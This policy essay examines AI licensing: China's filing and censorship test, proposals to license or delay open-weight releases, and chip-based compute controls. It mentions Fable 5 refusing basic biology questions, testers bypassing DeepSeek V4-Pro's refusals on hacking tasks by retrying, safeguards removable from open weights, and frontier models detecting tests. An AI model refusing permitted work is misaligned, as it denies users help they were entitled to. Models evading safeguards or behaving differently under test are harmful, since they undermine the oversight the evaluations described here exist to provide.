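China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the mainland public. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this requirement applies to nearly every public chatbot and image generator, according to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Article 2 exempts companies and universities that develop or use AI without offering it to the public.

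A draft from April 2023 was much broader and would have required every provider to pass an assessment before launch. Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and some government research institutes objected, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial vendor, and the CAC narrowed the rules within three months.

Mondaq's business guide *企业AI备案了吗？* explains the two procedures. A company must file its service with the CAC if it trained the model itself or runs an open-weight model that nobody has filed. A company whose product only calls a filed model over the internet can register with the CAC's local office instead. No published rule specifies how much a company can retrain a filed model before it needs its own filing.

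Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a filing takes three to six months, including provincial and then national review, and that a registration takes two to three months. The Measures set no deadline, so unlike an American drug application under the 1938 law, an application can't succeed just because the regulator fails to act in time. The Measures also don't require the CAC to give reasons for a refusal, and they don't provide for an appeal, though other Chinese laws may offer some remedy.

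China's filing for large models is a license if officials can keep a service off the market until they are satisfied with it. ChinaTalk found that officials test the model directly over several rounds, and that this filing is much harder than an older one for algorithms, which it calls largely a formality. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) classes the large-model filing as a business registration requirement, and the Chinese word for filing means putting something on record. Registration is an accurate description of the algorithm filing, and the lighter procedure for apps is also closer to registration than to licensing.

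China also enforces the filing requirement. A national campaign that began in April 2026 made missing filings one of its first targets. Mondaq reports that officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and similar products in the first stage, though for a range of offenses.

### What the test measures

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, explains how to test a service. Its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it is meant to support filing, so an applicant has good reason to follow it.

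The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offenses such as infringing copyright, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

| What the tester checks | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
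|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers contain any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

Companies may have to prepare far more questions than this. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2024, before the standard existed, which put the number of test questions at 20,000 to 70,000. Companies also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

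Some of the eight risks listed under socialist core values, such as promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred, would be familiar in other countries. Others are political, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. The eighth is any other content that Chinese law prohibits, so the list can grow without anyone revising the standard.

The model must answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, without producing the forbidden content, so a developer can't pass the test by making it refuse to discuss politics. The test therefore influences what a model says about these subjects as well as what it leaves out. Still, a limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea in itself, and customers who complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions might have welcomed one.

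The 31 risks do not include helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, listed malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that might deceive people or copy itself as long-term concerns that companies should pay attention to.

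An answer that helped a terrorist might still count as a failure, for endangering someone's health, for example. But the pass mark applies to the average across all the risks, and the bank needs only 20 questions about endangering health. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 would include about ten of them. A model that failed all ten and answered everything else acceptably would score 99 percent. The test allows a tenth of answers to fail, which may be tolerable if the worst of them are rude or biased, but one set of working instructions for a deadly virus could be too many. Because its main test doesn't check for catastrophic risks, the Chinese system is poor evidence about whether licensing can prevent a catastrophe.

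Controls continue after release. The *Journal* reported that services had to cut off users who asked improper questions three times in a row or five times in a day. A 2025 guideline puts serious violations of socialist core values in the same class of incident as large data leaks, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

### Delays, refusals and small firms

The CAC had cleared 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later, according to *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (MLex, 2026). *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (ABC Color, 2026) puts the latest total at 1,245 services, including those the CAC added from September and October 2026, plus 955 registered apps. It notes that these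 figures don't count models or companies.

They also don't show how strict the CAC is. The 133 services it cleared in those two months could have come from 140 applications or from 1,000. The CAC announces successful applications, but there seem to be no public figures on those it refused or those that companies abandoned.

Apple's experience suggests that clearance can be slow. Apple Intelligence, the AI system on iPhones, reached American users in 2024 but completed its Chinese filing only on July 8, 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). The filing number seems to contain a date in June 2025. If Apple applied then, it waited more than a year, though business decisions may have caused some of the delay, since Apple planned to use Alibaba's model in China. Foreign ownership doesn't rule out clearance, because the CAC announced clearances for Apple and Samsung along with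 Huawei, Xiaomi and three other phone brands, as 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports. But AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?* warns that companies with foreign investors can find it hard to get approval even for the older algorithm filing.

Established developers probably don't wait that long for every upgrade. Ten leading Chinese AI companies released 16 new models in September 2026, according to a *Nikkei* count cited in UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*. If each model had needed a full filing, the companies would have been selling models that were several months old. The standard requires only an in-house safety assessment after an important update, although Mondaq notes that a major change may require amending the filing. If updates work this way, a company with a cleared service can improve it quickly while a newcomer is still waiting for its first approval.

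For a small firm, the cheapest way into the market is to rent a cleared model from a larger one and register an app. Many firms have done this, but it leaves them dependent on their supplier. A startup can avoid that dependence by running its own version of an unfiled open-weight model, but it must then go through the full filing. Woo reports in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test* that specialized agencies now help companies pass the test. The agencies' existence suggests that passing takes skill or time that some applicants lack. There is no good estimate of how many small firms gave up.

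### Many competitors under one censor

If the argument about fixed costs is right, licensing should leave a few large companies in control. China's companies do bear such costs, but several still compete at the top of the Chinese market. UDN's article lists new models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and MiniMax, and says many of these companies are concentrating on small, cheap models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and others have published open-weight models with more than a trillion parameters, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026). Both trends suggest competition, since a monopolist would have little reason to cut prices or give away its best models.

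Counts of companies are less informative. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months, whereas The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) gives a total of 10,740 AI companies in June 2026. They must be using very different definitions, and neither figure shows which companies have the customers. The CAC's count of 1,245 cleared services has the same weakness, since it would be the same even if one service had 90 percent of all users.

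The competition is also mostly among Chinese companies. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) notes that China blocks Western chatbots, and TC260's 2024 document required anyone building a service on another company's model to use a model on file with the regulator. Chinese developers may have more room to compete with one another because the state keeps out some of their strongest rivals.

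Even so, the Chinese case disproves the claim that licensing must create a private monopoly. It doesn't rule out that licensing tends to concentrate a market, since China might have had even more competitors without the filing system. China also helps companies in other ways, and the Measures themselves promise support for chips, shared computing power and public training data.

*Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with the same questions, asked in Chinese from accounts that appeared to be in New York. All three followed the official line on China's political system, ideology and territorial claims, so the controls reached even users who seemed to be abroad. The controls aren't perfect. In the system's first months, The Decoder reported an experiment in which approved models could still discuss sensitive topics. The authorities also remove content afterward,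 and took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated material in one three-month period, according to Semafor.

A user in China can choose among many chatbots without finding one that will freely criticize the party, because every supplier has had to pass the same political test. The English licensing order of 1643 served both the censors and the leading publishers, but China's system shows that a government can censor without giving any one company a monopoly.

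Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, which gave them an obvious opportunity for regulatory capture. But a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also helped draft it, and the companies are rivals that don't necessarily want it to favor the same firm. Their right to compete also depends on the state, because Article 21 of the Measures allows officials to suspend a service for serious violations. The government can license many AI companies if it wants to, and it can later reverse that policy.

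### How Chinese officials and lawyers defend the system

Article 3 of the Measures commits the state to placing "equal emphasis on development and security", and Chinese officials don't usually describe the filing system as a means of protecting the party. Niu Yibing, the CAC's deputy head, said in April 2026 that AI helps people produce good content but makes it harder to recognize false information and protect personal data. He concluded that the state has to guide AI while promoting its development (黃, *網信辦：就《數字虛擬人信息服務管理辦法》公開徵求意見*). The agency's director, Zhuang Rongwen, had said earlier that the services were "forcefully driving economic and societal growth" (Jiang, *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth*).

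In *平衡与发展* (2023), the Chinese lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 defend the final rules as more tolerant of an immature technology than the draft. They argue that exempting research greatly reduced the burden on developers, and that exempting internal use reassured companies that wanted to use AI to make their own staff more productive. These exemptions are sensible if the danger comes from what the public reads, but less so if a model could do serious harm before its release, as in the Hugging Face attack.

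Another defense is that companies know what to expect. A Chinese developer can read the list of risks, the number of questions and the pass marks, whereas the Trump administration has kept its framework for frontier models secret. China's numerical requirements are clearer, but a precise pass mark doesn't help much with a vague offense such as harming the national image, because a developer can't know in advance everything that officials will consider harmful.

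Semafor, citing the *Journal*, reports that some officials hesitate to regulate too much because doing so might make China a second-tier AI power. This may explain why the CAC has cleared so many services, and it suggests that competition with the United States restrains Chinese regulators more than any right the developers have.

### What the Chinese case can't settle

China's government controlled publishing and the internet long before chatbots existed. The TC260 document took its definition of illegal and unhealthy information from existing rules for online content. Without a filing system, the state could still have punished companies for their models' output. The system let officials check services before release, but their political aims predated it. China's example therefore shows that a government can use AI licensing for censorship, but it doesn't show that licensing would turn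 a government with independent courts and a free press into a censor. Critics elsewhere can still reasonably worry that a future government would inherit a licensing system and use it to censor.

The Measures also regulate services much more than training, so China's experience can't show whether a license to train would concentrate power over capability.

That limit may be shrinking. Draft ethics rules from August 2025 would require experts to review research on highly autonomous decision systems and on systems that guide public opinion, according to Mondaq. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and agents. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered with the authorities to release models openly and license them abroad. The Commerce Ministry said most AI technology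 could still leave the country. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* quotes a state media account, which argued that the aim was to draw boundaries rather than simply to restrict exports, and that companies' concerns had shaped the draft. But a developer that offers no chatbot in China, and so does not have to file with the CAC, may now have to deal with another ministry before it publishes a model.

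## Open-weight models: who must prove what before an irreversible release

Officials who license a chatbot can suspend it later if it turns out to be dangerous. They can't do this once a developer has published the model's weights, so their only chance to stop an open release is when they decide whether to license it.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains what the developer gives up. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model, but it permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. They may not need to, since the institute's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals on some hacking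 tasks by trying a few more times.

There may also be no operator to license, because thousands of strangers may run copies of the model, many of them altered. Large models are a little easier to regulate. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the U.S. Commerce Department, noted in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, which can receive takedown requests. But this advantage is temporary. *Open-weight models*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, lists the finding that models small enough for a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

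### Proposals to license or delay open release

In 2023, two US senators wrote to Meta with concerns about Llama, its family of downloadable models. According to IEEE Spectrum, they accepted that open-source software helps science but thought centralized models were easier to control. Members of Congress have since proposed that frontier models be released openly only if they are licensed as low-risk. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which opposes these bills, warns that they would make it a crime to upload or even download an unlicensed model.

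Other proposals would delay open release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers should not open-source some highly capable models, at least at first, and looks for other ways to get the same benefits. *Some thoughts on open-source AI (copied over from a recent twitter thread)* suggests that open models should ideally trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world can prepare for the biggest risks. Open models now trail by less than that, so someone would have to slow their developers down.

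In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei rejected a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The same test could be harder for an open model to pass. If a closed model helps testers plan a cyberattack, its developer can add monitoring and try again, but a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on monitoring. Research on safer ways to train open models, which Amodei mentioned, might narrow this difference.

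Some states are considering making developers liable for what third parties do with their models. AI Frontiers argues that closed developers could bear this liability more easily because they control how people use their models. If the liability were severe enough, it would amount to a ban on open release, since open developers could do little to avoid it.

A license would also raise the constitutional question that Bernstein's case left open. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any system for licensing them to include First Amendment protections.

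### Who would lose access

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to the developer. It can adapt the model to its work, and the developer can't change or withdraw it. Anthropic's customers had no such protection when Fable 5 became unavailable overnight in June 2026.

Startups and universities would also lose models they can modify instead of paying to train their own. AI Frontiers reports that by August 2025, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also depends on open weights.

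Criminals might lose much less, because Chinese companies make many of the leading open models and an American license would not stop them from publishing. A law could forbid American businesses to use those models, but Amodei points out that people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A national license would therefore reduce misuse mainly when an American developer was about to publish a model more dangerous than any that people could already download.

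### The marginal-risk test

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test based on that comparison with what people can already do. The test assesses marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could do without it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the test's six steps.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser. Each exploit cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and that code can show an attacker where the flaw is.

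| Step | Applied to Firefox |
|---|---|
| 1. Specify the threat | A criminal uses GLM-5.3 to turn a published fix into an attack on people who have not yet received the update |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Skilled hackers can study fixes by hand, and criminals can try to trick a closed model into helping |
| 3. Assess existing defenses | Firefox normally updates itself, so each exploit has a short useful life |
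| 4. Show what open models add | Compare the $1,000 with the cost of the same exploit by the methods in step 2 |
| 5. Ask how hard it is to defend against the added risk | Mozilla could shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Criminals may be less skilled than Epoch's researchers at directing the model |

The fourth step is the hardest. The $1,000 cost of an attack using the open model has to be compared with what the attack would cost without it. If a criminal would otherwise have to pay an expert $20,000, the open model makes the attack 20 times cheaper, and many more people could afford it. If a closed model could be tricked into doing the work for $1,200, the open model adds very little.

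The fifth step depends on the target. Mozilla can probably deliver its updates faster, but a factory that updates its machines once a year can't easily do the same.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the research available in 2024 was insufficient to measure marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also noticed that people who disagreed had often completed different steps of the risk assessment. For example, one person might show that a model can explain how to grow a dangerous microbe, and another might show that a library book explains it too, but neither would have shown how much risk the model adds.

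The test is neutral as a way of organizing evidence, but as a rule for deciding what to restrict, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction. If nobody can show added harm, the developer may publish. AI Frontiers openly defends this default. It would permit powerful open models unless evidence established with confidence that they posed an unacceptable risk that a less burdensome measure could not reduce, though it would accept mandatory outside evaluations before release. A legislature could keep all six steps and still reverse the burden by requiring the developer to show that the added harm was small.

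### Small increments and late evidence

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also allow a large total risk. If regulators block only releases that add more than 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, ten developers could each publish a model that adds 0.3 points. Every release would pass, but together they would add three points.

Kapoor and colleagues' second step partly answers this objection because its baseline is the risk without any open models, rather than without the newest one. By that measure, the tenth model is part of a group that adds three points of risk. But blocking it would prevent only 0.3 points, since the other nine are already public. To prevent most of the harm, a regulator would have to stop the first few models, when there was least evidence against them.

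*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on the day of release can't determine how much harm will follow. Users may later train a model in ways that weaken its protections, and frontier models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework proposes new evaluations after important changes, and the strictest scrutiny for open models that surpass the best closed ones. New evaluations are useful, but if one shows that a published model has become dangerous, officials can only warn people and improve defenses.

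### From monitoring to an exemption

In 2024, the U.S. government considered restricting open weights. NTIA (2024) compared three policies: restricting weights, continuing to evaluate them while building the capacity to respond, and accepting and promoting openness. On July 30, it recommended the second, which meant monitoring the risks without restricting the models then available. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Developers therefore stayed free to publish, which in effect put the burden of proof on the government.

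The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licenses to export the most advanced closed model weights but exempted published weights. The government never enforced the rule and announced its formal repeal in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The dispute returned in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of frontier American models at a much lower price. A White House official said that Moonshot had improperly trained it on American models' answers, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, as Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restricting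 open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The administration's secret framework for reviewing frontier models, finished in August, reportedly exempts American open-weight models (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. In September, a bill that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026). By mid-October, the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its trade blacklist over the alleged copying (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, 2026).

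The exemption means that officials review releases a company could reverse, but not irreversible ones. This makes some sense while American open models are well behind the frontier, but a review prompted by a jump in ability must happen before the developer publishes the weights. Tech Policy Press argues that the duty to reduce a model's risks shouldn't depend on a business decision to publish it. For now, the developer alone makes that decision, and people who might suffer from a mistake can't challenge it beforehand.

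### How far behind are open models?

If open models trail closed ones, defenders have some time to prepare for each new ability before anyone can download a model that has it. Recent estimates of that time are fairly close together.

| What the researchers measured | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best one available each day | 4 months on average |
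| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking ability, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI used a generous definition of catching up when it estimated that open models lag closed ones by four months on average. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the comparisons. If Epoch had required the open model to score higher outright, the lag would have been six months. Epoch also warned that it may have understated the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best closed models.

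AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so its 2026 figures suggest that defenders have less time than before. In AISI's main simulated attack, which it thought would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. But the simulated network had no defenders.

These lags are an unreliable timetable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open equivalent between August and November, but AISI said its results did not predict whether open models would match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found Kimi K3 significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. The Decoder reports that the evaluators also found that Kimi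 K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

Price matters as well as ability. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with either of two Claude models, but would cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was worse at these attacks, but a criminal could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

These studies estimate how soon people will be able to download a model with a given ability, which covers part of the marginal-risk test's fourth step, but none of them measures harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by a large international group of experts, agrees that nobody can recall open weights and that their safeguards are easier to remove than those of closed models. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which may choose ineffective rules if they act early but leave people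 exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report is good evidence of what experts agree on, but it can't show how much danger a particular model adds.

### A trial that both sides can cite

The best direct evidence on biological weapons comes from a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks resembling the work needed to build a virus from its genetic code. Some could use AI models, and others had only the internet.

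The main outcome was whether participants completed the whole core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2 percent did, and in the internet group 6.6 percent did, a difference of about one person. When the researchers pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

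If the government must show added harm, this trial gives it no grounds to restrict a model. Affirmative safety instead requires the developer to show that the added harm is small, which it has not done, because an increase of 2.6 times is still plausible. The two rules would therefore lead to opposite decisions even if everyone read the data correctly.

The trial is also partly out of date. OpenAI's o3, one of the leading models of mid-2025, scores 147 on Epoch's general index, and Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scores 148. If general scores reflect ability in biology, people can now download models roughly as capable as those the novices used, and newer open models may help more. The trial is even weaker evidence about trained biologists, who would start with the skills the novices lacked.

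### The value of waiting

When the evidence is this uncertain, it may be better to choose an option that can be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this idea precise in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness whose value people would understand better later. They showed that preservation has extra value because it leaves both choices open, whereas development destroys the wilderness for good. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

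The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Publishing it now brings a benefit of 4 in the first year. In later years it brings another 20 if it is safe and does 16 of harm if it is dangerous. The expected value of publishing now is

4 + (½ × 20) − (½ × 16) = 6

If the government waits a year and finds out which kind of model it is, it loses the 4 but publishes the model only if it is safe. The expected value is then half of 20, or 10, so waiting is better. The threshold formula for drug approval left out this benefit of learning.

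Waiting is better only because the government learns something. If it knew no more after a year, publishing then would be worth 2, and publishing at once would have been better. A closed release can provide some of that knowledge, because the developer can see how people try to misuse the model. Defenders can also use the time to repair software. But if another company publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the harm happens anyway and the delay achieves little.

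The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Nobody can recall a model that is good at hacking, but programmers can fix the flaws it finds, so the danger may shrink. Amodei fears that biology will be different, because someone with a capable model might make a pandemic virus quickly while vaccines and other defenses take years.

### Can a restriction be undone?

Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that the cautious choice leaves both options open, but a restriction on open weights might not. Companies that sell closed models would profit from it and could lobby to keep it. Engineers who know how to build and adapt open models would take other jobs, and their customers would rebuild their systems around rented models. The agency in charge would have staff, a budget and an incentive to find new dangers.

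In the example, if the government might keep the restriction even after learning that the model was safe, waiting is worth 10 multiplied by the chance that the government would lift it. At 60 percent, waiting is worth 6, the same as publishing now. Below that, publishing is better. A supporter of delay therefore has to argue that officials will probably give up the power when the evidence no longer supports it. Delay may also make the model less valuable. If a safe model were worth only 12 after a year because newer ones had overtaken it, waiting would again be worth 6, even if officials were certain to lift the restriction.

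Past controls have varied widely in how long they lasted. The controls on Fable ended within weeks, and the license requirement for publishing encryption code ended within a decade. But English press licensing lasted much longer, and American law still requires proof that drugs work, more than 60 years after the 1962 amendments introduced that requirement.

Restrictions are still easier to reverse than publication, because a legislature can repeal even a badly entrenched law but cannot recall every copy of a model. But that difference is a better argument for a delay than for an indefinite ban. Congress could make each delay expire after, say, six months unless officials produced new evidence of danger.

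Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* goes further, proposing that leading AI companies commit to releasing capable open models in exchange for the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. They would release the models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, and that few may be both.

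### What openness can and can't check

The companies' July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), argues that open weights keep AI from concentrating in a few hands because many businesses can compete to host and adapt the same model, and customers can switch suppliers without losing what they have built. The letter accepts that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse, but says closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't see. Many of the signers have something to gain, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers. Anthropic, which didn't sign, sells closed models that compete with open ones.

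The letter is most convincing about market power. The Manhattan Institute notes that any company with servers can offer Chinese open models, and that competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. A small business benefits from these lower prices even if it never downloads a model.

Running a large model independently is much harder. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least 13 of them. A university could manage this, but most households couldn't. Training a new frontier model costs far more, and AI Frontiers concedes that only a few well-funded companies may be able to do it. Those companies can also stop releasing their weights. Meta once championed open frontier models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, as available only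 through Meta's own service.

Open weights do less to check the power that comes from having the most capable models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates that the best open model is about six months behind the best closed ones, and argues that this limits the threat of an open model taking over, at least if the stronger closed models are under control. But the same gap limits how much open models can help against a company or government that misuses the newest closed model, particularly one it has never released. An open model that caught up would be a better check on that power, though it would also give defenders no time to prepare.

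Just Security doubts that open release is the only way to spread power. Legislators could require companies to serve any qualified customer, or pay for the kind of shared research center Konwinski wants. Under either approach, someone could still cut off a dangerous user, but they could also cut off everyone else. No one can cut off a person who already has a copy of the weights and the machines to run it.

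## Worldwide permission enforced through chips

Someone with a model's weights still needs machines to run it, and training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, most of which come from Taiwan. The strictest licensing proposals therefore regulate the chips, so that nobody anywhere could carry out a large training run without permission.

### A national plan and a world treaty

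*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a national version in which governments would turn their AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of license. A developer would need a training license for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to show how it would limit the risks and shut the model down. A data center or cloud company would need a compute license if its machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. Anyone building a product on a licensed model would need an application license, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

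The compute license would cover fairly small facilities. An Nvidia H100 performs almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 100 of them would reach the limit. Those chips would have to run constantly at full speed for more than three years to reach the training threshold. The low limit makes it harder to split a training run among unlicensed sites, but it would probably also apply to universities and businesses that could never train a frontier model.

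ControlAI would ban AI systems of any size that can surpass humans at general tasks, escape their environment or improve other AI systems. Amodei's proposed waiting period would only slow the use of AI to improve other AI systems. ControlAI's proposed regulator could revoke an offender's licenses, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades.

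Training runs below 10²² operations would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit all its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The 10²⁴ limit is a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The treaty would presume that anyone who broke the limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence, and the developer would bear the entire burden of proof.

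A limit on computing power weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, and a developer would not need permission to do it. They therefore want to restrict research on better methods too, with interviews of researchers and protection for whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work.

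### From a register to a switch

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared facility. The country would give the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. It would need approval to move any of the chips. Even a broken chip would stay on the register until officials certified that it had been destroyed.

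Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own enough to be affected. Sixteen of these chips could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A secret developer would have to wait that long or link many small clusters, which the treaty also forbids.

A register can become inaccurate because owners can move chips. A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a coded message and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers from the server. This can expose smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing.

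A renewable hardware license would go much further. Each chip would need a signed digital certificate that expired after, say, three months, and without a new one it would slow down or stop. Officials could therefore restrict a smuggled chip without finding it, by declining to renew its license. But whoever issued the certificates could also disable a foreign hospital's computers, deliberately or by mistake, and so could anyone who stole the signing key.

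Scher and colleagues describe remote checking as an early-stage technology and note that owners could evade some controls by refusing to update their chips' software. They propose that inspectors with physical access to the chips do the checking at first, and that the coalition develop tamper-resistant controls later.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks before a company exports advanced chips, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Tech* (2026), a news item posted by Senator Banks's office, reported in July that the bill would probably go into the Senate's annual defense bill. In May, the Senate passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to Senator Warner's office (2026).

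| Part of the system | What the strict plans want | What existed by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Every cluster above 16 H100s, worldwide | National export records, but no world register |
| Location checks | Continuous tracking of chips | A bill in Congress, not yet law |
| Renewable license | Chips that reveal or limit what they run | No legal requirement; the Chip Security Act avoids one |
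| Inspections | Officials on site before and during training | Precedents for nuclear and chemical sites, none for AI |
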